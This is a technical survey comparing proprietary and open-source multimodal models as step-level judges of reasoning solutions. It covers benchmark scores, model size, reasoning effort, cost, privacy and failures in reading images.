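A judge that approved every step on ProJudgeBench would probably score 78%. GPT-4o is the only untrained model clearly above that baseline. InternVL2.5-38B matches it, as does a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model at 77.9%. (The results table calls this model Qwen2-VL and the text calls it Qwen2.5-VL, so the version is uncertain.) Gemini 2.0 Flash, a proprietary model, scored only 72.5%.

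Step accuracy alone would therefore favour InternVL2.5-38B over Gemini, but the scores for naming error types suggest otherwise. A judge can name an error's type only if it has flagged the step. If these scores are shares of all error steps, each is a minimum for the judge's recall. The minimum is 45% for GPT-4o, 36% for Gemini, 34% for the Qwen model and 17% for InternVL2.5-38B. With 21.6% of steps wrong,

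step accuracy = 0.216 × recall + 0.784 × (1 − false alarm rate),

so each minimum recall also implies a minimum false alarm rate: 4% for GPT-4o, 10% for the Qwen model, 17% for Gemini and 4% for InternVL2.5-38B. (Unreadable verdicts on correct steps would count as false alarms here.) InternVL2.5-38B may owe its higher step accuracy to flagging little. A user who wants to find errors, and has people to check the flags, might still prefer Gemini.

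Results on VisualProcessBench give little support to the claim of a significant gap between proprietary and open-source judges. In the original test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched GPT-4o and scored two points below Gemini 2.0 Flash. It beat both on the college-level questions from MMMU. The next-best untrained open-source judge, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 52.6, eight points below Qwen, so the choice among open-source models mattered more than the choice between Qwen and Gemini.

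The proprietary judges' lead on PRMBench-V comes from Google's Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 33%, while three open-source models tied at 28% and GPT-4o scored 27%. Chan and colleagues published these results in July 2026, but the judges they tested are much older.

The M-JudgeBench task on process errors has 738 pairs of solutions. Both solutions in a pair reach the correct answer, but one contains an inserted error, and the judge must pick the sound one. GLM-4.5V, an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, chose correctly in 97.6% of pairs with a misread image, 99.6% with a faulty deduction and 99.2% with an incidental slip, such as a miscopied symbol. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary model, scored 99.2%, 97.5% and 92.5% on the same three error types. These scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best judges. The task is also easier than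 ordinary grading, because the questions are relatively easy and the judge can compare the altered solution with a clean one. Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead in the rest of the benchmark, where the judge must tell a correct answer from a wrong one, often between solutions of very different length. Over all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.8%, GPT-5 with thinking 56.6% and GLM-4.5V with thinking 52.8%.

Xiong and colleagues had people compare pairs of solutions to 126 reasoning problems on up to five criteria, including logic, factual accuracy and use of the image. The solutions in each pair were either both correct or both wrong, so checking the final answer could not show which was better. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people on 81% of the individual criteria, and InternVL3.5-38B on 70%. o4-mini got every criterion right for 53% of the problems, compared with 37% for InternVL3.5-38B. However, InternVL3.5-38B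 scored about the same as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The selection of pairs probably favored InternVL3.5-38B in that comparison, because the researchers had discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all agreed about overall quality. This removed many of the pairs that those three judges found easy.

### MMErroR and the models of early 2026

*MMErroR* deserves the most weight in this comparison because it covers the newest models and experts checked every flawed chain three times. When told that a chain contained an error, Gemini 3 Pro Preview named the error type correctly in 66.7% of cases. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro scored 64.8%, GPT-5.2 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0%. The best open-source model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, scored 60.2%, the same as the proprietary Grok-4. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%, and always naming the most common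 type would score 44%.

With 1,997 chains, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so Gemini's lead over Kimi-K2.5 is too large to be chance, but Claude's could be.

The gap between Gemini and Kimi-K2.5 grew from about six points to ten when the judge could also answer "no error". Gemini lost five points and Kimi-K2.5 nearly nine. This version of the task is closer to real use, where nobody tells the judge that a solution is flawed. But three other proprietary models lost more than Kimi-K2.5. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro fell by 10 points to 54.6%, Grok-4 by 13 to 47.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max by 18 to 40.0%.

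Gemini's ten-point lead over Kimi-K2.5 may overstate how much better it judges reasoning, because this test does not penalise false alarms. If Gemini is simply more inclined to flag errors, its lead would shrink on a set that included correct chains.

The overall scores also don't show the large differences between subjects. In chemistry and materials, Gemini named 69.8% of the error types and Kimi-K2.5 named 51.6%. In earth and environmental science, Kimi-K2.5 scored 66.7%, the highest of any model, and Gemini scored 65.4%. Someone who grades geography problems has less reason to pay for a proprietary judge than someone who grades chemistry.

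Models tend to judge reasoning better on problems they can solve. For each of five models, the researchers drew 200 questions whose errors the model had named correctly and 200 whose errors it had misnamed, then asked it to answer the original questions. Gemini answered 85.5% of the first group correctly and 74.5% of the second, and GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% and 71.5%. When no judging scores exist, a model's accuracy at solving the user's problems is therefore a useful hint, but only a hint, since Gemini could still answer about three quarters of the questions whose errors it had misnamed.

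Naming the error type correctly matters most when the diagnosis goes back to a model that will revise the solution. On another sample of 200 questions, Gemini answered 81.0% correctly without help and 82.5% after seeing a flawed reasoning chain. Marking the step that contained the error raised accuracy to 84.0%, and naming the error type raised it to 90.5%. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct gained less from knowing the type, with accuracy rising from 78.5% without help to 84.5%.

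### Differences between test procedures

*Grounding the Score* (2026) retested judges on VisualProcessBench and found a larger gap between proprietary and open-source judges than the original test had. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1, and Qwen3-VL-235B, the best untrained open-source judge, scored 58.5. The researchers then gave each judge a list of facts that a separate model had extracted from the image, and gave less weight to verdicts on steps that relied on doubtful readings. Gemini rose to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B to 65.5, which narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 3.1.

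This suggests that part of the gap comes from reading the image, where outside help is possible. But the other open-source judges gained only one to three points. Qwen3-VL-235B also wrote the examples used to train the fact extractor, so the lists may have suited it unusually well.

Changing the test procedure can shift a judge's score by more than the gap between two judges. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 in the original test and 57.2 in the retest, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 57.9 to 53.6. Both drops are larger than Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 2025. If a user took one judge's score from the first paper and another's from the second, a lead of three or four points would not show which judge is better. Gaps of nine or ten points within a single test are harder to dismiss.

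### Why the leader changes with the type of error

On ProJudgeBench, the order of the judges depends on the error. The table gives the share of each type that the judge named correctly.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 72B | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 52.9% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| Visual interpretation | 9.6% | 26.6% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Numerical calculation | 40.9% | 30.2% | 39.9% | 27.1% |
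| Symbolic calculation | 27.2% | 5.7% | 30.7% | 8.3% |
| Knowledge | 16.1% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 17.5% |

One reason is that detecting different types of error takes different skills. A judge can check a line of algebra from the text alone, so a model that is good at mathematics but weak at reading images will do well on calculation errors and badly on misread images. Labelling habits may matter too. If GPT-4o tends to call any mistake a reasoning error, it will score well on that type and badly on the others, even when it flags the right steps. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know which wrong labels each judge gave.

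In the triangle problem from the first section, the Qwen judge would be a reasonable choice for catching the faulty subtraction in step 4 but a poor one for catching the misread angle in step 2, where Gemini would be better. A user who can afford both judges could have Qwen check the calculations and Gemini check the claims about the image.

Small leads on a single type of error are less reliable. Among untrained judges, open-source ones score highest on two of PRMBench-V's nine error types: redundant steps (26% against 23%) and contradictions between steps (41% against 38%). With 907 cases per type, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain both leads. The proprietary judges' lead on misread images (30% against 24%) is more convincing.

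*MMPCBench* (2026) found a similar split when models criticised flawed questions instead of solutions. Qwen3-VL-235B led on contradictions within the text, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were strong on some errors involving both text and image.

### The newest models

A search found no step-level tests of models newer than those in MMErroR. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026) includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but studies how explanations mislead judges. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (October 2026) still uses GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as its proprietary judges.

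The newest models are probably better judges than their predecessors, since they solve harder problems, but how much better is unknown. The gain from a new generation can be small. In the 2026 retest on VisualProcessBench, Qwen3-VL-235B scored only 1.3 points higher than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These results also do not show whether the gap between proprietary and open-source judges has grown or shrunk since early 2026.

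### Agreement between an open-source and a proprietary judge

One argument for an open-source judge is that it reaches the same conclusions as a proprietary one. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 828 tasks that combine images or video with software tools. GPT-4o and the open-source Qwen-14B each scored the models' work using human-checked reference solutions. The paper describes the two sets of results as nearly identical and concludes that others can reproduce the benchmark without a proprietary judge.

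The two judges' published scores for final answers rank the models in nearly the same order. Both judges put o4-mini first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second, GPT-4o third and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fourth, and the rank correlation over all ten models is 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The two judges rank models very differently on individual steps. One of the measures is grounding, meaning whether each step refers correctly to what is in the image or video. GPT-4o ranked itself first of ten, and Qwen-14B ranked it sixth. GPT-4o ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth, and Qwen-14B ranked it joint first. The rank correlation is −0.07, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

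GPT-4o may favour its own output, but this comparison cannot prove it, because Qwen-14B may have been the weaker judge. Ashraf and colleagues cite the 2023 Qwen language model, which takes only text and so could check a claim about an image only against the written reference. They also report that human scores for grounding, on a sample of 100 tasks, correlated strongly with GPT-4o's.

Even near-perfect agreement on rankings would be weak evidence that two judges agree on steps. Suppose a share p of a model's steps is wrong, and a judge has recall r and false alarm rate f. The judge will flag a share

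f + p(r − f)

of the steps. This share rises with p whenever r is larger than f, so even a poor judge will rank models correctly if it has enough data and treats them all alike.

Suppose two models get 20% and 30% of their steps wrong. A good judge with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 22% and 30.5% of their steps. A poor judge with 30% recall and a 20% false alarm rate flags 22% and 23%. Both judges rank the models correctly, but on the better model, 82% of the good judge's flags are correct, compared with 27% of the poor judge's. If the judges' mistakes are independent, they agree on only 34% of the steps that are wrong. The poor judge might be adequate for a leaderboard, but it would be too unreliable to tell a student which line to correct.

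### Price, privacy and control

The cost of a proprietary judge grows with the number of solutions it grades. Choosing among eight candidate solutions for each of 10,000 questions means grading 80,000 solutions, and a prompted judge must write a verdict for each. With an open-source judge on the user's own hardware, the cost per solution is the machine's hourly cost divided by the number of solutions it grades in an hour. A machine that costs $4 an hour and can grade 400 solutions in that time would cost one cent per solution if it were always busy, and ten cents if it were idle nine tenths of the time. Open-source judges therefore suit large, steady workloads, while a proprietary service may be cheaper for an occasional audit.

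The best open-source judges also need a lot of hardware. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* ran five open-source judges one at a time on a single graphics processor, but the largest had only 11 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, GLM-4.5V about 210 and Qwen3-VL-235B about 470. A data-centre processor of the kind used in that study has at most 80. Someone with one such processor cannot run most of the open-source leaders in the table at the start of this section, so the relevant comparison for them is between the proprietary judge and a smaller open-source model.

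Renting a large open-source model from a hosting company means the user doesn't need to own the hardware, but it gives up some privacy. If the judge runs on the user's own machines, the images and solutions stay there. This can be the deciding factor for medical scans, unpublished exam papers or pupils' homework, which the user may have no right to send to another company. With any outside service, whether the model is proprietary or open-source, privacy depends on the contract and on how long the company keeps the data.

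Version changes are a problem for work that lasts months, because the maker of a proprietary judge can update the model behind a name or withdraw it. Verdicts from before and after the change are then no longer comparable. Two of the Gemini judges discussed here were temporary releases. ProJudgeBench used an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and MMErroR used a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. M-JudgeBench follows the better practice of giving a date for each proprietary version, such as 6 August 2024 for GPT-4o.

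In the VisualProcessBench retest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored three points lower and GPT-4o-mini four points lower. If both teams ran the same Qwen weights, that model's drop must come from the prompt, the scoring or the way they ran it. GPT-4o-mini's drop could have the same causes, but OpenAI might also have changed the model, and outsiders cannot check. Anyone who relies on a proprietary judge should record the exact version and date, save the raw verdicts, and periodically rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled solutions to detect changes. Users of open-source judges should save the weights, prompt and software settings.

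Open weights also give users access to token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is. These can be used to score each step instead of only labelling it correct or incorrect, as VisualPRM does. If a judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.55 on one step and 0.98 on another, the user can send the first step to a person and accept the second. The user can also change the probability required to accept a step, trading missed errors for false alarms. A proprietary service may return these probabilities for only some models, or not at all. The user can ask such a judge the same question ten times and count the answers, but this costs ten times as much and gives a coarser score.

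Researchers who have a judge's weights can also examine why it failed. *MMErroR* traces how Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct connects words with parts of the image. In a case the model judged correctly, it connected "darkest cone" with the right region. In a case it got wrong, it did not connect "arrow" with the direction the arrow pointed. A user can then retrain the judge on the errors it misses, which is rarely possible with a proprietary model.

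### Testing the candidates on one's own solutions

Because results vary so much with subject, error type and procedure, a small test on the user's own material is a better guide than a difference of a few points in a published table. The test should compare the best proprietary judge the user can afford with the best open-source judge they can run, using the same prompt and the same numbered steps for both.

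The test does not have to be large. Suppose the two judges differ by six points in step accuracy, and exactly one is right on 20% of the steps. If steps were independent, about 430 labelled steps would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Steps in the same solution tend to share mistakes, so two or three times as many steps would be safer, or roughly 90 to 140 solutions of the length found in VisualProcessBench. Annotating that data set cost about 50 cents per solution. Expert labels for difficult material will cost many times more, but they are still likely to be a small part of a large grading project's budget.

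## Choosing a model size and a reasoning budget

Most open-source model families come in several sizes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models from 2 to 235 billion parameters (2B to 235B). The family has "instruct" versions, which answer directly, and "thinking" versions, which first write a long chain of reasoning. A larger model and a longer chain both use more compute, but they do not improve a judge equally.

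### Size within one family

The judges in the table have no special training for grading. The ProJudgeBench scores and most of the VisualProcessBench scores date from early 2025. Kuang and colleagues added the Qwen3-VL scores later that year, and the PRMBench-V scores appeared in July 2026.

| Family | ProJudgeBench, step accuracy (%) | VisualProcessBench, macro F1 | PRMBench-V, strict accuracy (%) |
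|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 8B: 25.6; 26B: 66.7; 38B: 78.9 | 8B: 48.0; 26B: 49.2; 38B: 50.8; 78B: 52.6 | 8B: 9; 78B: 28 |
| InternVL3 | – | – | 8B: 20; 78B: 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 11.5 | 7B: 51.0; 72B: 60.5 | 7B: 8; 72B: 26 |
| Qwen3-VL | – | 2B: 51.1; 8B: 61.1 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision | – | 7B: 44.4; 72B: 52.3 | – |
| Gemma 3 | – | – | 4B: 13; 12B: 22; 27B: 28 |

Larger models score higher in every family, but the size of the gain can depend heavily on the benchmark. Between 8B and 38B, InternVL2.5 gains 53 points on ProJudgeBench and fewer than three on VisualProcessBench. Much of the ProJudgeBench gain may come from the larger model following the output format better, though Ai and colleagues read it as a clear effect of scale on the ability to evaluate reasoning.

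On ProJudgeBench, a score as low as 25.6% probably reflects unreadable output, because the judge has to copy out every step. Differences in how often the output is readable could explain all three judges' scores, even if none of them can find errors. Suppose that the scoring program counts unreadable verdicts as wrong and that each judge approves every step it manages to report. Approval is right for 78.4% of the steps, so the 8B model would get its published score by producing readable verdicts for 33% of the steps, the 26B model for 85%, and the 38B model for all of them.

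From smallest to largest, the real judges named the type of 6.8%, 13.5% and 17.1% of the errors. Dividing these figures by the estimated readable shares gives 21%, 16% and 17%, which suggests that the larger models were better at completing a long list but no better at finding what was wrong. The readable shares are inferred, so this is only a plausible account, but it agrees with the nearly flat scores on VisualProcessBench. It would also explain how the 8B model could reach 84.5% on ProJudgeBench after training on grading examples, with no increase in size.

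Chan and colleagues found that models had similar trouble following instructions on PRMBench-V. They put a worked example in the prompt because models struggled without one, but the small model LLaVA-NeXT-7B still often answered the question instead of looking for errors in the solution.

The InternVL2.5 scores on VisualProcessBench are flat partly because they are all close to 50, the most that random flagging can achieve. If the 78B model raised false alarms as often as the 8B model did, its score of 52.6 would mean it caught about 20% of the errors, compared with 13.5% for the 8B model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, average problem-solving accuracy over seven reasoning benchmarks rose much more, from 32.8% at 8B to 46.0% at 78B. How much a model improves at solving problems is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves as a judge.

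Models in one family can also differ in more than size. InternVL2.5-8B combines a 7B InternLM language model with a 300M image encoder, while the 78B version combines Qwen2.5-72B with a 6B encoder. Gemma 3 is a better test of the effect of size because all three sizes use the same type of image encoder. Its strict accuracy on PRMBench-V rises by five or six points with each doubling of size. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 gain about as much per doubling, and InternVL3 gains between two and three points.

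From 4B to 12B, Gemma's precision rose from 64% to 77%, while its recall slipped from 61% to 58%. From 12B to 27B, precision stayed almost the same and recall rose to 72%. The 4B model and GPT-4o both found 61% of the errors, but more of the 4B model's flags were false. It might be good enough where people check every flag, but it would be a bad choice for rejecting solutions automatically.

PRMBench-V may exaggerate the benefit of size for some model families, because its standard prompt describes the type of error to look for, which a judge would not be told in ordinary grading. Chan and colleagues also ran a version in which the judges had to work out the error type themselves. InternVL2.5-8B improved from 9% to 14% and the 78B model fell from 28% to 20%, so the gap between them shrank from 19 points to six. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to understand the descriptions,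 while large ones benefit from them. However, the gap between the largest and smallest models hardly changed for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the advantage of size in those families does not depend on the description.

### A newer small model or an older large one

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.1 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 60.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the previous generation that is nine times its size. The two evaluations handled neutral steps differently, which could shift the result by about two points in either direction, so the models are roughly level. Qwen3-VL-8B also leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of almost the same size, by ten points, which is too large a gap to be explained by the handling of neutral steps.

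A model can still be too small to judge steps. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 51.1, about the same as the older 7B model and barely above random flagging. Yet it can answer most ordinary questions about images. Its thinking version scores 79.9 on MMBench, a test of such questions, compared with 85.3 for the 8B version.

InternVL shows the same pattern on PRMBench-V. The 8B model improved from 9% to 20% between versions 2.5 and 3. Its image encoder stayed the same, but its language model changed from InternLM to Qwen2.5, and its training also changed. The 78B model scored 28% in both versions, so a new generation may help small judges more than large ones. Someone running a 72B judge from early 2025 has reason to try a current 8B model before paying for a larger one.

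Results from text-only judging also suggest that gains from size level off. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *ProfBench* by having experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting decide whether reports met specific criteria, then asked language models to do the same. The overall score is macro F1 minus a penalty for favouring some models' reports over others'. Llama 3.1 improved from 63.1 at 8B to 70.7 at 70B, but only to 71.6 at 405B. Llama 3.3, a later 70B model, scored 74.1, so better training at the same size raised the score more than a nearly sixfold increase in parameters did.

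### Reasoning before the verdict

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps a multimodal judge comes from *MMErroR*, a 2026 test. The instruct version of Qwen3-VL-32B named 43.0% of the error types correctly. The thinking version named 59.3%, within a point of Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model and the best open-source judge in the test. When the judges could also answer "no error", the scores were 36.9% and 50.4%, so the thinking version kept most of its advantage.

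The gain varied by subject. The score rose from 28.9% to 52.2% in chemistry and materials, but only from 58.5% to 65.8% in biology and healthcare. Longer reasoning may help more when a judge has to work through a problem than when it mainly has to recall a fact, although subject scores alone are not enough to establish this.

The 16-point gap has two possible sources. The prompt in *MMErroR* asks only for the error type's label, so the instruct version probably chose one without writing any reasoning. The two versions were also trained differently. One could separate these effects by telling the instruct model to write a short analysis before its answer. If that closes most of the gap, a user can get most of the benefit by changing the prompt.

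Gemini 2.0 Flash performed almost the same on ProJudgeBench with and without thinking. The ordinary version scored 72.5% and the thinking version 72.6%, and both named about 35% of the error types. Ai and colleagues' prompt already tells every judge to solve the problem first, so the ordinary version may have done much of the same reasoning. The main obstacle may instead have been something that more reasoning does not fix, such as misreading the image or failing to copy out a long solution.

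That prompt also puts each verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation cannot change the verdict. Asking for the explanation first takes no extra compute and could help an instruct model detect an error before giving its verdict.

### How much reasoning to pay for

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. Most were text-only. Across these experiments, some reasoning was often much better than none, while further increases had mixed effects.

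In *ProfBench*, GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its series, improved from 55.0 to 73.6 when its reasoning effort was raised from "minimal" to "low". Its average output grew from 7 tokens to 141. It then outscored the full GPT-5 at minimal effort (71.9), and the whole evaluation cost $0.48 instead of $7.29. At high effort, GPT-5-nano wrote 1,309 tokens per verdict, and its score fell to 71.9.

The judge's agreement with the experts continued to rise, so the drop came from its favouring some models over others. For example, when the open-source model GPT-OSS-120B went from low to high effort, its macro F1 rose from 77.3 to 78.4, but the gap between the model it overrated most and the one it underrated most grew from 0.6 to 3.0 points. Wang, Jung and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning strengthens a preference for similar models, since the bias towards OpenAI's o3 generally grew with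 effort. A user who compares models from different companies should check for this bias before raising the effort.

More reasoning can also fail to improve a judge's agreement with the reference verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs at two reasoning settings. Raising the reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof left its agreement on which proofs pass at 84.0%, while the cost rose from 3.5 to 14 cents per proof. Only ten verdicts changed, and the changes cancelled out, though a true gain or loss of up to about three percentage points remains possible. On a different sample in the same study, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% to 84% between its lowest and highest settings. Gemini already reasoned at length by default, so it had less to gain.

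How much reasoning helps a judge depends partly on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that it helps most in mathematics and programming, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On factual questions, judges with and without reasoning usually agree, and reasoning sometimes makes a verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Most step-level grading is the kind of work that benefits from reasoning, but more of it may not help when the labels are debatable. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges scored 64.2% on ambiguous items at default effort and 64.5% at low effort.

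The most recent evidence on judging individual steps comes from *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), in which judges assess the actions of AI agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort identified the agent's current subgoal in 97.0% of cases, compared with 98.4% for people. More effort improved most scores, but it made some models too ready to judge a subgoal feasible. Some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small reasoning budget cut them off early. On a limited budget, a smaller model with more effort often beat a larger one with less, and cost less.

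For a judge run on the user's own hardware, compute gives a rough way to weigh model size against reasoning length. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8B judge can write 2,250 tokens with the compute that a 72B judge needs for 250. In 250 tokens, the larger judge could do little more than repeat a typical VisualProcessBench solution and add its verdicts, while the smaller one would have room to solve the problem first and then check each step. The estimate leaves out reading the image and the solution, which also takes less compute with the smaller model. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-235B activates 22 billion (hence the "A22B" in its full name), so it needs the memory of a very large model but much less compute than its size suggests.

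A sensible test would run two sizes of a current model, each with and without reasoning, on the same labelled solutions. The reasoning budget can also vary by subject. Wang, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B high effort for physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for everything else. It scored 78.2, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at under 2% of the cost. They chose this split after seeing the scores, so the model would probably score a little lower on new material.

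### When the solver is stronger than the judge

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the solution. Ai and colleagues tested each judge separately on each model's solutions in ProJudgeBench. Large judges graded small models' solutions well, but small judges failed when the roles were reversed. GPT-4o correctly judged 84.3% of the steps written by MiniCPM-V 2.6, an 8B model, while MiniCPM correctly judged only 15.7% of GPT-4o's steps.

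This contrast is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-4o scored 84.31% when judging MiniCPM's work, slightly below its 85.1% over all solvers. MiniCPM scored 15.69% when judging GPT-4o's work, less than eight points below its overall 23.3%. The two published figures, 84.31% and 15.69%, add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence for separate tests and may point to a reporting error.

Stronger solvers usually make fewer mistakes, so a judge that approves everything should score higher on their work. If the eight-point drop is real, it therefore suggests that MiniCPM produced fewer readable verdicts on GPT-4o's solutions, perhaps because they were longer or harder to copy out. It does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o's reasoning was too difficult for MiniCPM to follow.

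InternVL judges were more accurate on solutions from their own family. Ai and colleagues attribute this to shared architecture, training data and style of reasoning, which may make the solutions easier to follow. But InternVL's solutions may be easier for all judges, so measuring the family advantage requires subtracting the gain that other judges show on them. For example, if InternVL judges score 75% on InternVL's solutions and 70% on the rest, while other judges score 72% and 70%, the family advantage is five points minus two, or three points.

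A judge's higher accuracy on solutions from a related model can also hide mistakes the two models share. In the triangle problem, a judge that misreads the 50° angle as 40°, as the solver did, will approve step 2. It may still catch the faulty subtraction in step 4, so its overall accuracy would look respectable. Ai and colleagues found some support for this worry when they compared the errors two models made with the errors they detected. Both models often misread images and rarely caught misreadings in other models' solutions. They also made many calculation errors, but they caught a fair number of these in other models' solutions. A judge from another family is therefore a useful second check on claims about the image.

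Checking a step is often easier than finding it, so a judge doesn't need all of the solver's abilities. A weak model can verify that 180 − 40 − 60 is 80 even if it could not have planned the solution. A weak model has more trouble when a step relies on a theorem it doesn't know or a detail it can't see. VisualProcessBench gives some idea of the difficulty, since leading models of the time wrote its solutions. The four untrained 7B or 8B judges in the original test scored between 44 and 51, no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on the same solutions, but the models that need grading have also improved.

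A stronger solver makes the judge's flags less reliable even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge catches 60% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the solver's steps are wrong, 72% of the flags are right. If a better solver gets only 5% of its steps wrong, the figure falls to 24%. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtler, and if the judge catches just 30% of them, only 14% of its flags are right. Good results on weaker models' solutions may not carry over, so judges should be tested on solutions from the model they will grade.

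## Guarding against errors in reading the image

Judges are worse at catching false statements about the image than almost any other error. In the early 2025 results on ProJudgeBench, every leading judge except Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst on visual interpretation errors among the five types compared, and GPT-4o named only 9.6% of them correctly.

Part of this may be mislabelling, but judges also fail to flag some steps that misread the image at all. Kuang and colleagues classified 57 failures of VisualPRM-8B. In 20 of them, the largest group, the model approved a step that misread the image.

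A misreading of the image is rarely apparent from the text of a solution. In the triangle problem, step 3 follows correctly from the 40° in step 2, and nothing in the wording suggests that the figure shows 50°. A judge has to look at the figure to reject step 2.

### Misreading the image and following the text

A judge can approve a false visual claim because it misreads the image, or because it follows the solution's text when grading even though it reads the image correctly when asked directly. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often each happens.

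Researchers took correct responses to questions about images and had a model change visual details in them, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. The judge then had to rate the original above the altered response. When it failed, they checked whether it could answer a direct question about the image. If it could not, they counted the failure as a misreading of the image, and if it could, they concluded that the judge had followed the text instead.

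Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed in 30.5% of cases. It misread the image in 14.0%, and in 16.4% it could answer the question about the image but followed the text instead. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, misread the image in 9.4% of cases and followed the text despite being able to answer the question in 14.1%. For both judges, more than half of the failures were of the second kind. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had always relied on the image when it could read it correctly, its accuracy would have risen from 69.5% to about 86%.

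The split between the two causes is approximate because a misreading is counted as following the text if the judge guesses correctly on the direct question. The researchers' definition also counts a tie as a failure, and ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores on a short scale.

Another comparison also suggests that judges rely heavily on text. When the altered response contained bad reasoning as well as a false visual detail, the untrained judges preferred the original more than 80% of the time. When only the visual detail was false, their accuracy dropped by over 10%. Bad reasoning gives a judge grounds to reject a response without looking at the image.

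Training on altered responses reduced both problems. Park and colleagues' judge, which they built on Flex-Judge, misread the image in 6.7% of cases and followed the text in 7.6%.

The percentages do not carry over directly to step-level grading, because they come from small open-source judges comparing whole responses. A step-level judge has no unaltered version to compare with, so it may miss more errors. The misread value also recurs in later steps, which can make it look established. On the other hand, grading a single step focuses the judge on one or two claims that it might overlook in a long response. Both causes probably affect step-level grading, but in unknown proportions.

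A user can measure those proportions by repeating the experiment on labelled steps. The user collects the visual errors that the judge approved, writes a direct question about each misread detail, and asks the judge those questions without showing it the solution. Fifty errors are enough to estimate the proportions to within about 14 percentage points. If the judge answers most of the questions correctly, a change of procedure may be enough; otherwise, it needs help from a model that reads images better.

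### Proprietary judges that make little use of the image

The same weakness affects some of the best proprietary models. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score responses from 1 to 10. The researchers then replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture and asked for a new score. If the score falls from y to ŷ, the relative drop is

(y − ŷ) / (y − 1).

A drop of 1 means the score fell to the minimum, and a drop of 0 means it did not fall. The table gives average drops for some of the judges.

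| Judge | Image blacked out | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 |

With the image blacked out, a drop of 0.19 lowers a response's score from 9 to about 7.5, while a drop of 0.91 lowers it to 1.7. GPT-5.1 gave high scores to many responses it could not check. Gemini 3 Pro's scores changed little when the researchers altered the image in harmless ways, so general instability does not explain its large drops.

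The unrelated picture is a fairer test than the black rectangle because it contradicts the response. A judge shown a black rectangle might assume a technical fault and score the response on its plausibility. With the unrelated picture, the scores GPT-5.1 gave still fell by only 0.30 on average, a smaller drop than for the open-source Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

Replacing the whole image is a much cruder change than misreading one angle, so a judge that overlooks the replacement can hardly be relied on to notice a misread angle. Even a judge that notices the replacement may still miss small details. A low score here does not prove a model family is bad at finding errors. GPT-5.2, the successor to GPT-5.1, came within three points of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on *MMErroR*, where the task was to name an error that the judge knew was there. The GPT models may be able to check an image but often not do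 it when they only have to give a score.

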